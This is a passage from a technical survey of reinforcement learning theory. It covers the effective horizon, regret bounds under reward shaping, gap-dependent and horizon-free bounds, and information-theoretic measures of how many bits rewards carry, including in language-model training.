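Here H is the stochastic version of the effective horizon for the chosen k, D measures how complex the network's possible predictions are, and c is the factor by which an error can grow at each step of lookahead. The proof assumes that the network predicts well on data like its training data. This assumption is much weaker than those in most theory of strategic exploration, and neural networks often meet it in practice.

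Laidlaw and colleagues made the BRIDGE environments stochastic by giving each step a 25% probability of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the resulting environments, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best return. PPO solved 96 of the 155 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL succeeded in 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none of those where both failed. The number of steps SQIRL needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number PPO needed and 0.56 with the number DQN needed, while the correlation between PPO and DQN was 0.48.

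The researchers tuned SQIRL for each environment by trying every k from 1 to 5 and searching for the smallest m that worked, but they tuned PPO and DQN only slightly. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning, not as a practical replacement for it. Because these comparisons are between algorithms, they support the stochastic effective horizon less directly than the earlier table supports the deterministic one.

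### Tasks that end in success or failure

In principle, random play is enough to identify the optimal actions when the environment is deterministic, there is no discount and the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal in time. After any action, random play has some chance of reaching the goal exactly when some sequence of actions still leads there. Every action with a positive value under random play is therefore optimal, and every other action makes success impossible. Laidlaw and colleagues use this argument to prove that all such tasks are 1-QVI-solvable.

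*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) applies the same idea to language models that solve mathematics problems. The model writes its solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a checker rewards it only if the final answer is correct. The possible solutions form a deterministic tree, so choosing the token with the highest value under random play is optimal. In a small test environment with a table of values, this rule and Q-learning both found the best sequence.

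The argument fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one action wins immediately with probability 0.5, and another leads to a position from which a skilled player always wins but a random player wins only 10% of the time. The second action is better, but the first wins more often under random play.

Even without chance, being right in principle doesn't make learning fast. For goal tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

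H ≤ 1 + log_A [ln(2T) / p],

where p is the smallest chance that random play succeeds from any point where success is still possible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a single correct solution of ten tokens, uniformly random writing would find it about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. The sparse 20-move task has the same problem on a smaller scale: the values rank the first two actions correctly, but the learner needs hundreds of thousands of playouts to see any difference between them.

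## How rewards enter bounds on regret and sample complexity

The effective horizon describes learners that explore by random play. Theorists have mostly studied learners that explore deliberately, and the standard worst-case bounds for these learners barely depend on the reward function. UCRL2, a well-known example, has a regret of at most about D · S · √(A · T) over T steps, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The diameter D is the average number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this average is largest.

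None of these quantities depends on the rewards. Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, find this peculiar. Two tasks that differ only in their rewards get the same bound, even if one of them gives the maximum reward for every action, so there is nothing to learn.

UCRL2 is designed to maximise the average reward per step, without episodes or discounting. Its regret after T steps is T times the best possible average, minus the total reward it has collected. The corridor fits this setting if leaving state 4 takes the learner back to state 1. The best policy then collects a reward of 1 every four steps, an average of 0.25, and the diameter is 3, the distance from state 1 to state 4.

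### Optimism, and the cost of travelling

UCRL2 applies the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. For each action in each state, the learner keeps a range of average rewards and a range of transition probabilities that fit what it has seen so far. Among all the tasks within these ranges, it picks the one with the highest achievable average reward and follows the best policy for that task. The learner loses nothing if the real task is that good, and otherwise it soon collects evidence that narrows the ranges and leads it to try another policy.

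The diameter D enters the bound because a learner can be wrong about where an action leads. Such a mistake loses at most the span, which is the difference in value between the best and worst states. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span is at most D, because a learner in the worst state can reach the best one in at most D steps on average and gives up at most 1 per step on the way.

Dai and Walter observed that this overstates the loss, because the learner usually earns something while it travels. A step with reward r gives up only r_max − r, where r_max is the largest possible reward. They define the maximum expected hitting cost as

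κ = the largest value, over all pairs of states s and s′, of the lowest average total of (r_max − r) on the way from s to s′.

With r_max = 1, κ is never larger than D, and it can take D's place in the proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is then at most

34 · max(1, κ) · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)).

If every action gives the maximum reward, κ is 0. In the corridor κ is 3, the same as the diameter, because the learner earns no reward on the trip from state 1 to state 4. For the same reason, the new measure generally improves little on the diameter when rewards are sparse. The bound is also very loose. With δ = 0.05, the corridor learner would need about 115 million steps before the bound fell below T/4, which is the regret of a learner that never earned any reward.

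### Shaping changes the cost by at most a factor of two

Unlike the diameter, κ can differ between reward functions with the same optimal policy. Dai and Walter use potential-based shaping without a discount, which adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. The potentials cancel as before, and the contribution of the remaining terms to the average reward approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

The paper's example has two states. In each, the learner can stay or try to move to the other. An attempt succeeds 5% of the time, so a move takes 20 attempts on average. Both actions give a reward of 0.89 in state 1 and 0.9 in state 2, so the best policy moves to state 2 and stays there. Compared with the maximum reward of 1 per step, the learner loses an average of 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 going from state 1 to state 2, and 20 × 0.1 = 2 going back. κ is the larger of these, 2.2. The one-step gap is zero in both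 states because both actions give the same reward.

If state 2 has a potential of 0.1 and state 1 has a potential of 0, trying to move from state 1 gives an average reward of 0.895, and staying there gives 0.89. In state 2, trying to move gives 0.895 on average and staying gives 0.9. The cost of getting to state 2 falls by 0.1 and the cost of getting back rises by 0.1, so both are 2.1, and κ falls from 2.2 to 2.1. If the reward in state 2 had been almost 1, the cost of getting back would have been almost zero without a potential, and the best potential would have almost halved κ.

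Halving is the most that shaping can achieve. Write c(s, s′) for the lowest average cost of travelling from s to s′. The proof has four steps:

1. Shaping changes the cost of every route from s to s′ by the same amount, Φ(s) − Φ(s′). The cheapest route stays the cheapest, and its cost becomes c(s, s′) + Φ(s) − Φ(s′).
2. The trip back changes by the opposite amount, so the cost of the round trip stays the same.
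3. Take the pair with the highest cost before shaping, so that κ = c(s, s′). The round trip costs at least κ, because the trip back can't have a negative cost.
4. After shaping, the round trip still costs at least κ, so one of its two halves costs at least κ/2.

The new κ is therefore at least half the old one. It is also at most twice the old one, because subtracting the same potential restores the original reward. The theorem requires a finite κ and a best average reward below r_max, which together ensure that the route that gives up the least reward reaches its target state.

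### Why this does not contradict shaping with V⋆

Shaping with V⋆ cut the corridor learner's mistakes to at most one per wrong move, which looks like an improvement of much more than a factor of two. This is consistent with the theorem, which only limits a quantity in an upper bound for one family of algorithms. Dai and Walter stress this limitation and suggest that shaping may matter more with discounted rewards or with simpler learners that explore at random.

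The choice of measure matters even within their own example. In the average-reward setting, the optimal bias function replaces V⋆. It measures how much more a learner earns in total by starting in one state instead of another. State 2 is worth 0.2 more than state 1, because a learner in state 1 earns 0.01 less per step for 20 steps. The table shows what happens as the potential of state 2 rises to 0.2.

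| Potential of state 2 | One-step gap in both states | κ | Span of the optimal bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0 |

With a potential of 0.2, the one-step gap equals the long-run gap, as it does when V⋆ is the potential. But κ returns to 2.2, because the trip from state 2 to state 1 now has the highest expected cost. The span of the optimal bias can change by more than a factor of two, and here it falls to zero.

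The span is never larger than κ, so a bound that used it would be tighter. Dai and Walter noted in 2019 that a learner had to know an upper limit on the span in advance to benefit from it. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) removed this requirement for learners with a simulator. For learners that have to explore by acting, *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) greatly reduced the number of steps needed, without knowing such a limit, before the guarantee becomes optimal. With ten states, two actions and a span of 5, the number fell from about 10⁵³ for an earlier method to about 50,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

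The limits on reward size explain the rest. UCRL2 must be given the reward range in advance, and the theorem keeps that range fixed. This rules out any shaping in the corridor, because moves in both directions between neighbouring states have reward 0, and any difference in potential would make one of those rewards negative.

Suppose the designer can also change the reward range and uses the optimal bias (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for states 1 to 4) as the potential. Every rightward move then earns 0.25, including the exit, and every leftward move earns less. If the designer also tells the learner that no reward exceeds 0.25, going round the corridor forgoes no reward relative to that maximum, and κ drops from 3 to 0. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the best average reward now equals the maximum. The Q-learner in the earlier example had the same advantage, because its table of zeros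 was an exact upper limit on what it could earn under the V⋆-shaped reward.

### Using a guess to limit optimism

In *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, Dai (2022) treats shaping as a way to pass on expert knowledge that doesn't have to be exact. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) give an optimistic learner this kind of rough knowledge without changing its rewards.

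Their starting point is UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm for tasks with episodes of H steps. It adds a bonus to the reward of each action, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N tries, and then plans with the transition probabilities it has estimated. The designer supplies a guess Ṽ(s) for every state and a factor β for which V⋆(s) is never more than β · Ṽ(s). The new algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, uses the guess in two ways:

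- It scales the bonus by the guessed values of the next states instead of by H, so states with little to offer attract less exploration.
- It clips each estimated state value at β · Ṽ(s), so the learner never expects more from a state than the guess allows.

Clipping lets the learner discard whole regions. Suppose a path to the left is worth 1 and a path to the right leads to a region worth at most 0.4. If the guess is exact and β is 1.5, clipping caps the learner's estimate of that region's value at 0.6. The learner tries the right path a few times to learn where it leads and then never returns, no matter how many states in the region are unexplored. If β is 2.5 or more, the cap is at least 1, so clipping doesn't rule out the region.

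In general, an action is safe to drop if its reward plus the clipped value of what follows falls short of V⋆(s) by some margin Δ. Leaving out logarithms, the learner tries such an action about (β · Ṽ_max / Δ)² times, where Ṽ_max is the largest guess. States that it can reach only through such actions then drop out of the search. Over T episodes, the regret is at most on the order of

H · β · Ṽ_max · √(S_left · A · T · ln T),

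plus a term that grows only with powers of ln T but becomes large when Δ is small. S_left is the number of states that remain. (The logarithm also contains S, Ṽ_max and the permitted chance of failure.)

By this formula, pruning half the states lowers the main term by only 29%. Scaling the bonus seems to matter more, since it replaces a factor of H² with H · β · Ṽ_max, which is about 67 times smaller when H = 100, β = 1.5 and Ṽ_max = 1. The order was reversed in experiments by Gupta and colleagues, who tested an open grid, a corridor with the learner at one end, and a double corridor with the learner in the middle and the goal on one side. Using both changes usually worked best, followed by clipping alone and then scaling alone. The gain was much larger in the double corridor, where half the states are irrelevant, than in the single one.

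The researchers made their guesses by multiplying the true V⋆ by random factors, so they were wrong in scale but rarely misleading about direction. They also showed that the learner can choose β itself by trying several values during training, with similar results when β was moderate. The theorem explains how a rough estimate of V⋆ can help a learner that plans. It applies less directly to the hand-written dense rewards that engineers use in practice, which change the reward itself and are often used with learners that have no exploration bonus.

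Clipping works for much the same reason as the starting values in Wiewiora's equivalence. In both cases, the designer tells the learner how much a state could be worth before the learner visits it.

### Small gaps cost more samples

Long-run gaps enter regret bounds directly because a learner's regret is the sum of the long-run gaps of all the actions it takes. The total depends on how often the learner has to choose a bad action before it can rule it out.

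When outcomes are noisy, telling apart two actions whose values differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² tries, with an extra factor of ln T to keep the chance of error low. Each try of the worse action costs Δ, so the total cost is about ln T / Δ. For a single choice repeated 10,000 times, leaving out constants:

| Gap | Tries before the learner rules out the worse action | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 100 | about 31 |
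| 0.03 | about 10,000 | about 300 |
| 0.003 | more than 10,000 | at most 30 |

A smaller gap always takes more samples to detect, but shrinking the gap increases regret only up to a point, because each mistake loses little reward when the gap is tiny.

Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, extended this reasoning to tasks with many steps. This is harder because the value of an action depends on states further along that the learner may not know yet. For an optimistic algorithm and rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that regret is at most on the order of

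[the sum of H³ / gap over all suboptimal actions + H³ · N_opt / gap_min] · ln T,

plus a term that hardly depends on the gaps. N_opt is the number of optimal state-action pairs, and gap_min is the smallest positive gap. When T is small compared with the inverse gaps, a bound of order √(HSAT) applies instead. No algorithm that does reasonably well on every task can avoid the sum of inverse gaps, although this lower limit has H² where the upper bound has H³.

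The term with gap_min comes from optimism. Simchowitz and Jamieson construct a two-step task in which one state has a tiny gap and every other gap is at least 1/2. The optimistic algorithms of the time explore far more than this task requires. With 100 states and a smallest gap of 0.001, the inverse gaps add up to roughly 1,100, but the regret of these algorithms would scale with about 100,000, again leaving out constants.

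Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, reduced H³ to H², or to a measure of randomness when that is smaller. To compute this measure, they take the variance of the reward plus the optimal value of the next state for each action. They add these variances over an episode and take the largest average total for any policy and any state it passes through. In a deterministic task this total is zero and the gap terms disappear, leaving only the regret from trying everything, because without noise one try is enough however small the gap. They also proved that the sum over suboptimal actions can't be improved, apart from logarithms. Their measure has to include rarely visited states because these can still add a lot of regret over a long run.

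Q-learning can benefit from wide gaps too. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) gives the first regret bound that grows only logarithmically with T for a version of Q-learning that explores by random sampling instead of adding bonuses.

Potential-based shaping changes neither the long-run gaps nor the variance, so none of these gap terms can explain why it helps. The variance stays the same because whatever the next state's potential adds to the reward, it subtracts from that state's value. In the discounted corridor, the inverse gaps add up to about 31 whether the reward is the original, shaped with V⋆ as the potential, or shaped with the state numbers as the potential. But a Q-learner that starts from a table of zeros performs very differently on the three rewards.

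### The myopic exploration gap

Many practical learners add no bonuses and use ε-greedy exploration, choosing a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, call such exploration myopic because it ignores what the learner is still uncertain about. Their myopic exploration gap therefore differs from the one-step, or myopic, optimality gap.

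Suppose the learner's current greedy policy is π. To improve on it, the learner has to come across some better policy π′ while exploring around π. For tasks with a table of values, the myopic exploration gap of π is the largest value of

(the return of π′ − the return of π) / √c

over all policies π′. Here c is at least 1 and large enough that π and π′ both visit each state and action, at each time step, at most c times as often as the exploring learner does. The gap is wide if a clearly better policy lies within easy reach of random deviations. It need not be the optimal policy, since any improvement lets the learner move on.

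If every poor policy has a gap of at least α, the learner follows poor policies in at most about H² · d / α² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d measures the complexity of the possible value functions, and it is at most about S · A when they are stored as tables. Dann and colleagues also prove that some tasks need on the order of S / α² episodes.

One example of the gap is a grid where the learner has exactly 13 moves to reach a goal 13 squares away. Suppose it can move in four directions and picks one at random with probability ε = 0.1. The probability of a random move in any given direction is then 0.1/4 = 1/40.

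- If only the goal pays, a policy that heads the wrong way from the start may need 13 specific random moves in a row. Its gap is ½ · (1/40)^(13/2), which makes 1/α² about 3 × 10²¹.
- If small rewards of 1/26 lie along the shortest path, two squares apart, the learner can always improve by changing at most two moves. Then 1/α² is at most about 1.1 million.
- If the small rewards lead into a far corner, the learner soon learns to collect them all. From there it is as badly off as with the goal reward alone.

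All three reward functions have the same optimal policy. The example shows why dense rewards help this kind of learner only when they lead towards the goal.

A task can look easy to learn by its one-step gaps and hard by its myopic exploration gap, or the reverse. Dann and colleagues point out that the action with the highest immediate reward can be optimal in every state while rewards just beyond the next step still mislead an ε-greedy learner. The reverse happens in the 20-move task from the previous section. Delaying the rewards removes nearly all the one-step gaps, but the myopic exploration gap stays as wide as with dense rewards because, when values are stored in a table, it depends on the rewards only through each policy's return.

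For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't change the gap if the first and last potentials are zero. Dann and colleagues conclude that shaping works in practice because it changes how optimistic or pessimistic the starting values are, not because it improves ε-greedy exploration. Wiewiora's equivalence also suggests this.

### Whether long horizons are harder

A task with longer episodes usually offers more total reward, so its regret looks larger even if it is no harder to learn. For a fair comparison, theorists scale the rewards so that the total in any episode is at most 1. A task with one step per episode is a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a state, picks an action and receives a reward. With S states, A actions and K episodes, even the best algorithm for contextual bandits has regret on the order of √(SAK) in the worst case.

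In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes a learner needs must grow in proportion to H even after this scaling. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) disproved this with an algorithm that needs a number of episodes that grows only with powers of ln H. The algorithm lists policies, including at least one that is certain to be nearly optimal, and evaluates each on imaginary episodes pieced together from stored steps, so one real episode can help evaluate many policies. The list is so long that the algorithm takes exponential computing time.

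Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, achieved a regret of about √(SAK) + S²A with a practical amount of computation, leaving out logarithms that still include H. Later work removed H completely, at first for a high price:

| Result | Bound without H, leaving out other logarithms | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | (SA)^O(S) / ε⁵ episodes to come within ε of the optimum | exponential in the number of states |
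| 2022 | regret of √(S⁹A³K) | far above √(SAK) |
| 2026 | regret of √(SAK) + S⁸A³ | large second term |

The 2021 result comes from *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, and the 2022 result from Zhang, Ji and Du's *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. The newest is from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026). Its proof uses the fact that, with nonnegative rewards, a state's optimal value never rises as time runs out. After rounding, the values for a million time steps therefore reduce to a limited number of distinct cases, and the proof has to check only those.

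The 2026 bound settles the question in principle, but the older one with ln H is often better in practice. For four states, two actions and episodes of a million steps, the second term is about 440 in the older bound and 524,000 in the 2026 bound. The first term of the 2026 bound exceeds its second only after about 34 billion episodes.

All these results count episodes, and a longer episode also gives the learner more steps to observe. They assume that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode. If the probabilities can change at every step, the learner has more to learn and a factor of √H is unavoidable.

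The scaled bounds hold even when the whole reward arrives in a single step, so in the worst case a learner that explores deliberately needs about as many episodes with sparse rewards as with dense ones. Random play can still take exponentially long with sparse rewards, because it doesn't seek out actions it hasn't tried enough, as a deliberate learner does. Zhou and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward function from the start, and remark that learning it is not the main difficulty. A learner that plans with a model can work out the long-run consequences of rewards, so bringing those rewards forward helps it little. It still has to find out where its actions lead, and a guess like the one in UCBVI-Shaped helps by ruling out places before the learner has explored them.

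## How many bits a reward carries about good behaviour

The guess in UCBVI-Shaped speeds up learning because it rules out possibilities in advance. Rewards also rule out possibilities, and information theory measures how many. Its unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

### Bits needed and bits received

The entropy of an uncertain quantity X is the average number of bits someone gains by learning its value:

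H(X) = −(the sum of p · log₂ p over the possible values, where p is the probability of each).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely actions has 2 bits. The mutual information I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) is the average drop in the entropy of X when someone learns Y. It is 0 if X and Y are independent.

In the four-room task, specifying one optimal action in each of 49 states takes up to 49 × 2 = 98 bits. It takes fewer if two moves are equally good in some states, and far fewer if the learner already has a map. If that learner also knows that exactly one square holds the goal, it needs only log₂ 49 ≈ 5.6 bits to identify the square, and can then work out the optimal actions by planning.

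Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that, if all possible transition dynamics are equally likely at the outset, an optimal deterministic policy for n states and m actions carries exactly n · log₂ m bits about the environment for any non-constant reward function. Those bits are about where actions lead, which a learner can observe without receiving any reward.

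A pass-or-fail result carries at most 1 bit, and it carries that much only when half of all attempts pass. It carries 0.47 bits when 10% pass and 0.08 when 1% pass. At 0.08 bits per episode, a learner that had to get all 98 bits from such results would need at least 1,200 episodes.

A reward at every step can carry more information. In the task with 20 moves and two choices at each, identifying the one correct sequence takes 20 bits. The table shows the average number of bits a random episode gives a learner that considers all sequences equally likely.

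| Rewards | Bits in the total reward | Bits in the separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Dense until the first mistake | 2 | 2 |
| Delayed | 2 | 2 |
| Sparse, shaped with V⋆ | 0.00002 | 2 |
| Every move marked right or wrong, even after a mistake | 3.2 | 20 |

Delaying the reward does not change the number of bits, just as it did not change the effective horizon. Shaping with V⋆ adds bits only if the learner sees each reward separately, because the separate rewards show where the first mistake was.

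### Policy information capacity

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, used mutual information to compare the difficulty of whole tasks. Their measure, PIC, is the mutual information between a policy's parameters and its return:

PIC = H(return) − the average over policies of H(return | policy).

The subtraction removes the variation in returns that comes from luck and leaves the part that comes from the choice of policy. If half of all policies always pass and the other half always fail, PIC is 1 bit. If every policy passes half the time, the returns vary just as much, but PIC is 0 because the choice of policy doesn't affect the chance of passing.

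To estimate PIC, the researchers set a neural network's parameters at random, ran the network for many episodes without training it, and repeated this with other random parameters. They sorted the returns into bins and calculated both entropies from the counts.

They also give a reason why high PIC should make learning easier. Suppose a learner compares two policies by their average returns over N episodes each. If the returns are normally distributed with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it ranks them wrongly with probability at most

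exp[−(N/2) · ((μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁ + σ₂))²].

If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, running 24 episodes of each policy reduces this to 5%. High PIC suggests widely spread means and little noise, which also keep Laud and DeJong's variance-mean ratio small.

A variant, policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable for whether the episode counts as optimal. An episode with return r counts as optimal with probability exp[(r − r_max) / η], where r_max is the highest return. The researchers choose the η that maximizes the mutual information. POIC gives most weight to differences between returns near r_max and doesn't require sorting returns into bins.

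Furuta and colleagues tested both measures on 13 control tasks, with 56 million random episodes for each. To estimate each task's difficulty, they scaled the final scores of 10 to 23 learning algorithms and settings to a common range and averaged them.

| Measure | Correlation with trained learners' scores | Correlation with random policies' scores |
|---|---|---|
| POIC | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| PIC | −0.30 | 0.40 |
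| Entropy of returns | −0.35 | 0.46 |
| Variance of returns | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Number of action dimensions | −0.54 | −0.26 |

POIC did well, and its correlation was still 0.78 without the three tasks where POIC was highest. PIC did worse than the number of action dimensions. However, the comparison covered only thirteen tasks and judged the measures against the score at the end of training, not the speed of learning.

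PIC can be misleading, as the continuous version of MountainCar shows. In this task, a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It gets a reward of 100 at the top and a small penalty for every push. The task had the highest PIC of all 13, probably because random policies differ so much in how hard they push. But those bits are about saving energy, which leads learners away from the goal. Of the 23 learners, 16 finished with an average return of 0.00, the same as a car that never moves.

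The estimation method also inflates PIC in some tasks. With 1,000 episodes per policy, the estimated entropy of a single policy's returns can't exceed the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, however noisy the policy is. The entropy across all policies, sorted into 100,000 bins, can reach 11.5 nats. In the Pendulum task, the average for single policies was 6.8 nats, close to the limit, so part of the task's high PIC may come from having too few episodes.

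POIC has its own limitation with pass-or-fail rewards. If any given policy always gets the same result, PIC and POIC both depend only on how evenly policies split between passing and failing. A task that 99% of random policies pass scores 0.08 bits, the same as a task that 1% pass.

The researchers also compared reward functions within a single task, training PPO on 16 for a robot arm that had to reach a target and 16 for a point moving through a maze. Both measures correlated positively with the results. With the arm, widening the region that counted as reaching the target from 0.01 to 0.15 raised PIC from 0.024 to 0.561 and PPO's score from 0.009 to 0.586. Multiplying a distance penalty by ten hardly changed PIC, an advantage over ExpRD's score, which depends on scale. The maze results are harder to interpret because the published figures for PIC and for PPO's score are identical for all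 four sparse rewards, which looks like a copying error.

Each score in this test came from the reward function that the learner trained on, not from a common standard. The test therefore shows which rewards are easy to maximise. Furuta and colleagues warn that a designer must check separately whether a reward reflects true success.

They consider the biggest limitation to be that the measures depend on the chosen distribution of policies. On a small three-step task, learners that started where POIC was high improved sooner than those that started where it was low. On larger tasks, both measures rose while the learner was improving and fell gradually after its performance levelled off.

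### Information between actions and returns

PIC treats an episode as a whole, while Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, look at single actions. Credit assignment means working out which actions led to a result. They argue that sparse rewards, often blamed for making this difficult, are not themselves the cause. If a designer adds the same positive constant to every reward, the rewards are no longer sparse, but the learner knows no more than before.

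This works when all episodes have the same length. In the corridor, where the learner decides when to leave, any constant above 1/9 makes staying inside forever better than leaving.

They propose measuring the mutual information between the action A and the return Z that follows it, given the state S:

I(A; Z | S) = the average over visited states and actions of D(p(Z | s, a) ‖ p(Z | s)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the returns after a particular action with the returns after the policy's usual mix of actions. A task is information-sparse if this quantity is at most some small ε for every policy the learner might start with.

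In the 20-move task under random play, the return carries 1 bit of information about the first move when rewards are dense or delayed, because any return above zero means the first move was right. With sparse rewards, it carries about a millionth of a bit. Unlike one-step gaps, this measure therefore distinguishes the easy task with delayed rewards from the nearly hopeless one with sparse rewards.

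Arumugam and colleagues list reward shaping among the remedies for information sparsity. They give the negative distance to the goal as an example of a helpful bonus. Adding this bonus to each reward can raise the mutual information I(A; Z | S), but it may also change the optimal policy. Strict potential-based shaping shifts all returns from a state equally, so it leaves the mutual information unchanged, even with V⋆ as the potential.

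The measure also counts differences that do not affect which action is better. Suppose one action always gives a return of 1 and another gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. Their average returns are the same, so a learner that maximises average return has no reason to prefer either. Yet the return always identifies the action taken, which amounts to one bit of information if the learner takes each action half the time. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) accordingly treats data efficiency as dependent on which information an agent seeks and what it retains.

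Arumugam and colleagues offer several formulas for dividing credit among the steps of an episode. One measures how much the return still depends on a step when every other step is held fixed, which equals the entropy of the reward at that step given the steps before it. With delayed rewards, this formula would give the first 19 moves no credit, since their immediate reward is always 0. Another formula compares the probability of the action before and after learning the return, and it gives the first move its full bit. The researchers ran no experiments and leave open how a learning algorithm should use these quantities.

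### One bit per episode in language-model training

Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods on problems that a program can check. The model writes an answer of perhaps thousands of tokens and receives a single reward at the end. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, written by John Schulman in 2025, argues that such training takes in about one bit per episode, however large the model is. The argument has three steps:

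1. The update after an episode is a direction multiplied by one number, the advantage. The direction depends only on the model and the text it wrote.
2. The model wrote that text before it received the reward. The direction therefore carries no new information about which answers earn rewards.
3. Processing can't add information, so the update can't carry more than the advantage does. If the advantage takes one of B values, that is at most log₂ B bits.

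The experiments use LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which comes to about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. Rank 1, the smallest setting, added about 3 million parameters to a model with 8 billion and performed as well as training all the weights. Results were also similar across ranks on a larger set of harder problems. In supervised training, where the model learns to predict every token of given texts, low-rank versions fell behind once they ran out of capacity.

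These results fit the argument but leave the figure of one bit per attempt largely untested. Earlier research that Thinking Machines Lab cites found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the rank-1 version could store about 19 bits per attempt, so it might have done just as well if each attempt had supplied several bits.

One bit per attempt is probably too high. If a problem has one correct answer and the checker grades only the answer, 32 attempts can at best show which of 32 different answers is right, or that none is. This gives at most log₂ 33, or about 5 bits per problem, and lowers the total to about 50,000 bits. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing because the advantage is always zero.

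Thinking Machines Lab limits the claim to policy gradients. A learner that also predicts its observations, and so builds a model of its environment, could get much more information from each episode.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested the difference in 60 small training runs in which a learner had to memorise a number between 1 and N. Learners that saw the number needed a constant number of episodes, while learners told only "right" or "wrong" needed a number proportional to N. The second group learned more slowly than they would have if each episode had supplied one bit. For N = 1,024, ten bits are enough to identify the number, so a learner told "higher" or "lower" could find it in about ten guesses. But hearing "right" or "wrong" after a first guess supplies only 0.011 bits on average, because the guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right.

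*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) applies the same accounting within a single answer. If a partial answer will turn out correct with probability p, the remaining tokens must supply −log₂ p bits to make it correct. A token that raises this probability to p′ supplies log₂(p′ / p) of them. In the sparse 20-move task under random play, each correct move doubles the chance of success and so supplies one bit. A success carries 20 bits, but successes are so rare that the average episode carries only 0.00002 bits.

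The paper argues that policy gradients credit each token according to the bits it produces, because the token's advantage is p′ − p, the change in the chance of success. This is only approximately true, and only for small changes at similar levels of p. The first and last correct moves each supply one bit, but the last raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1, so its advantage is about 524,000 times as large.

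### Why a few bits can be enough

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares these figures with ordinary pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Pre-training provides up to 16 bits per token at first and about 3 later. A pass-or-fail reward provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens on long reasoning problems, and perhaps one per million on the longest tasks. Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits, that a model may not absorb all the information it receives, and that some bits are more valuable than others. He suspects that the lack of information will narrow what models learn, but not reduce their skill at the tasks developers train them on.

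Reinforcement learning has nevertheless improved language models quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, notes that ten training steps can bring strong gains. With 512 episodes per step, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, ten steps provide at most 5,120 bits. The essay argues that nearly all the bits in pre-training concern details that hardly matter for a given task, such as the exact wording of a sentence, while a reward for success concerns the task itself. It also says that models improve less when they learn to imitate their own successful answers token by token, although this gives them far more bits. It reports no experiments of its own, and the difference could depend on other features of the methods, such as whether the model also learns from failed attempts.

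To predict how much a learner's performance will improve, we need to know how much it still has to find out, as well as how many bits it receives. Suppose a model already has two ways of solving problems, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 10% of the time, and it uses each equally often. To raise its success rate from 50% to 90%, it only has to learn which way is better, which is one bit of information. Each attempt supplies about half a bit.

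The essay uses the same reasoning to explain why reinforcement learning from scratch is so slow. A model that had to learn language from pass-or-fail results would need an enormous number of bits and would almost never pass. In such cases, the number of bits learned can strictly limit performance. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) constructs a task with an unknown parameter in which each unit of expected reward requires at least 2.9 bits of information about that parameter.

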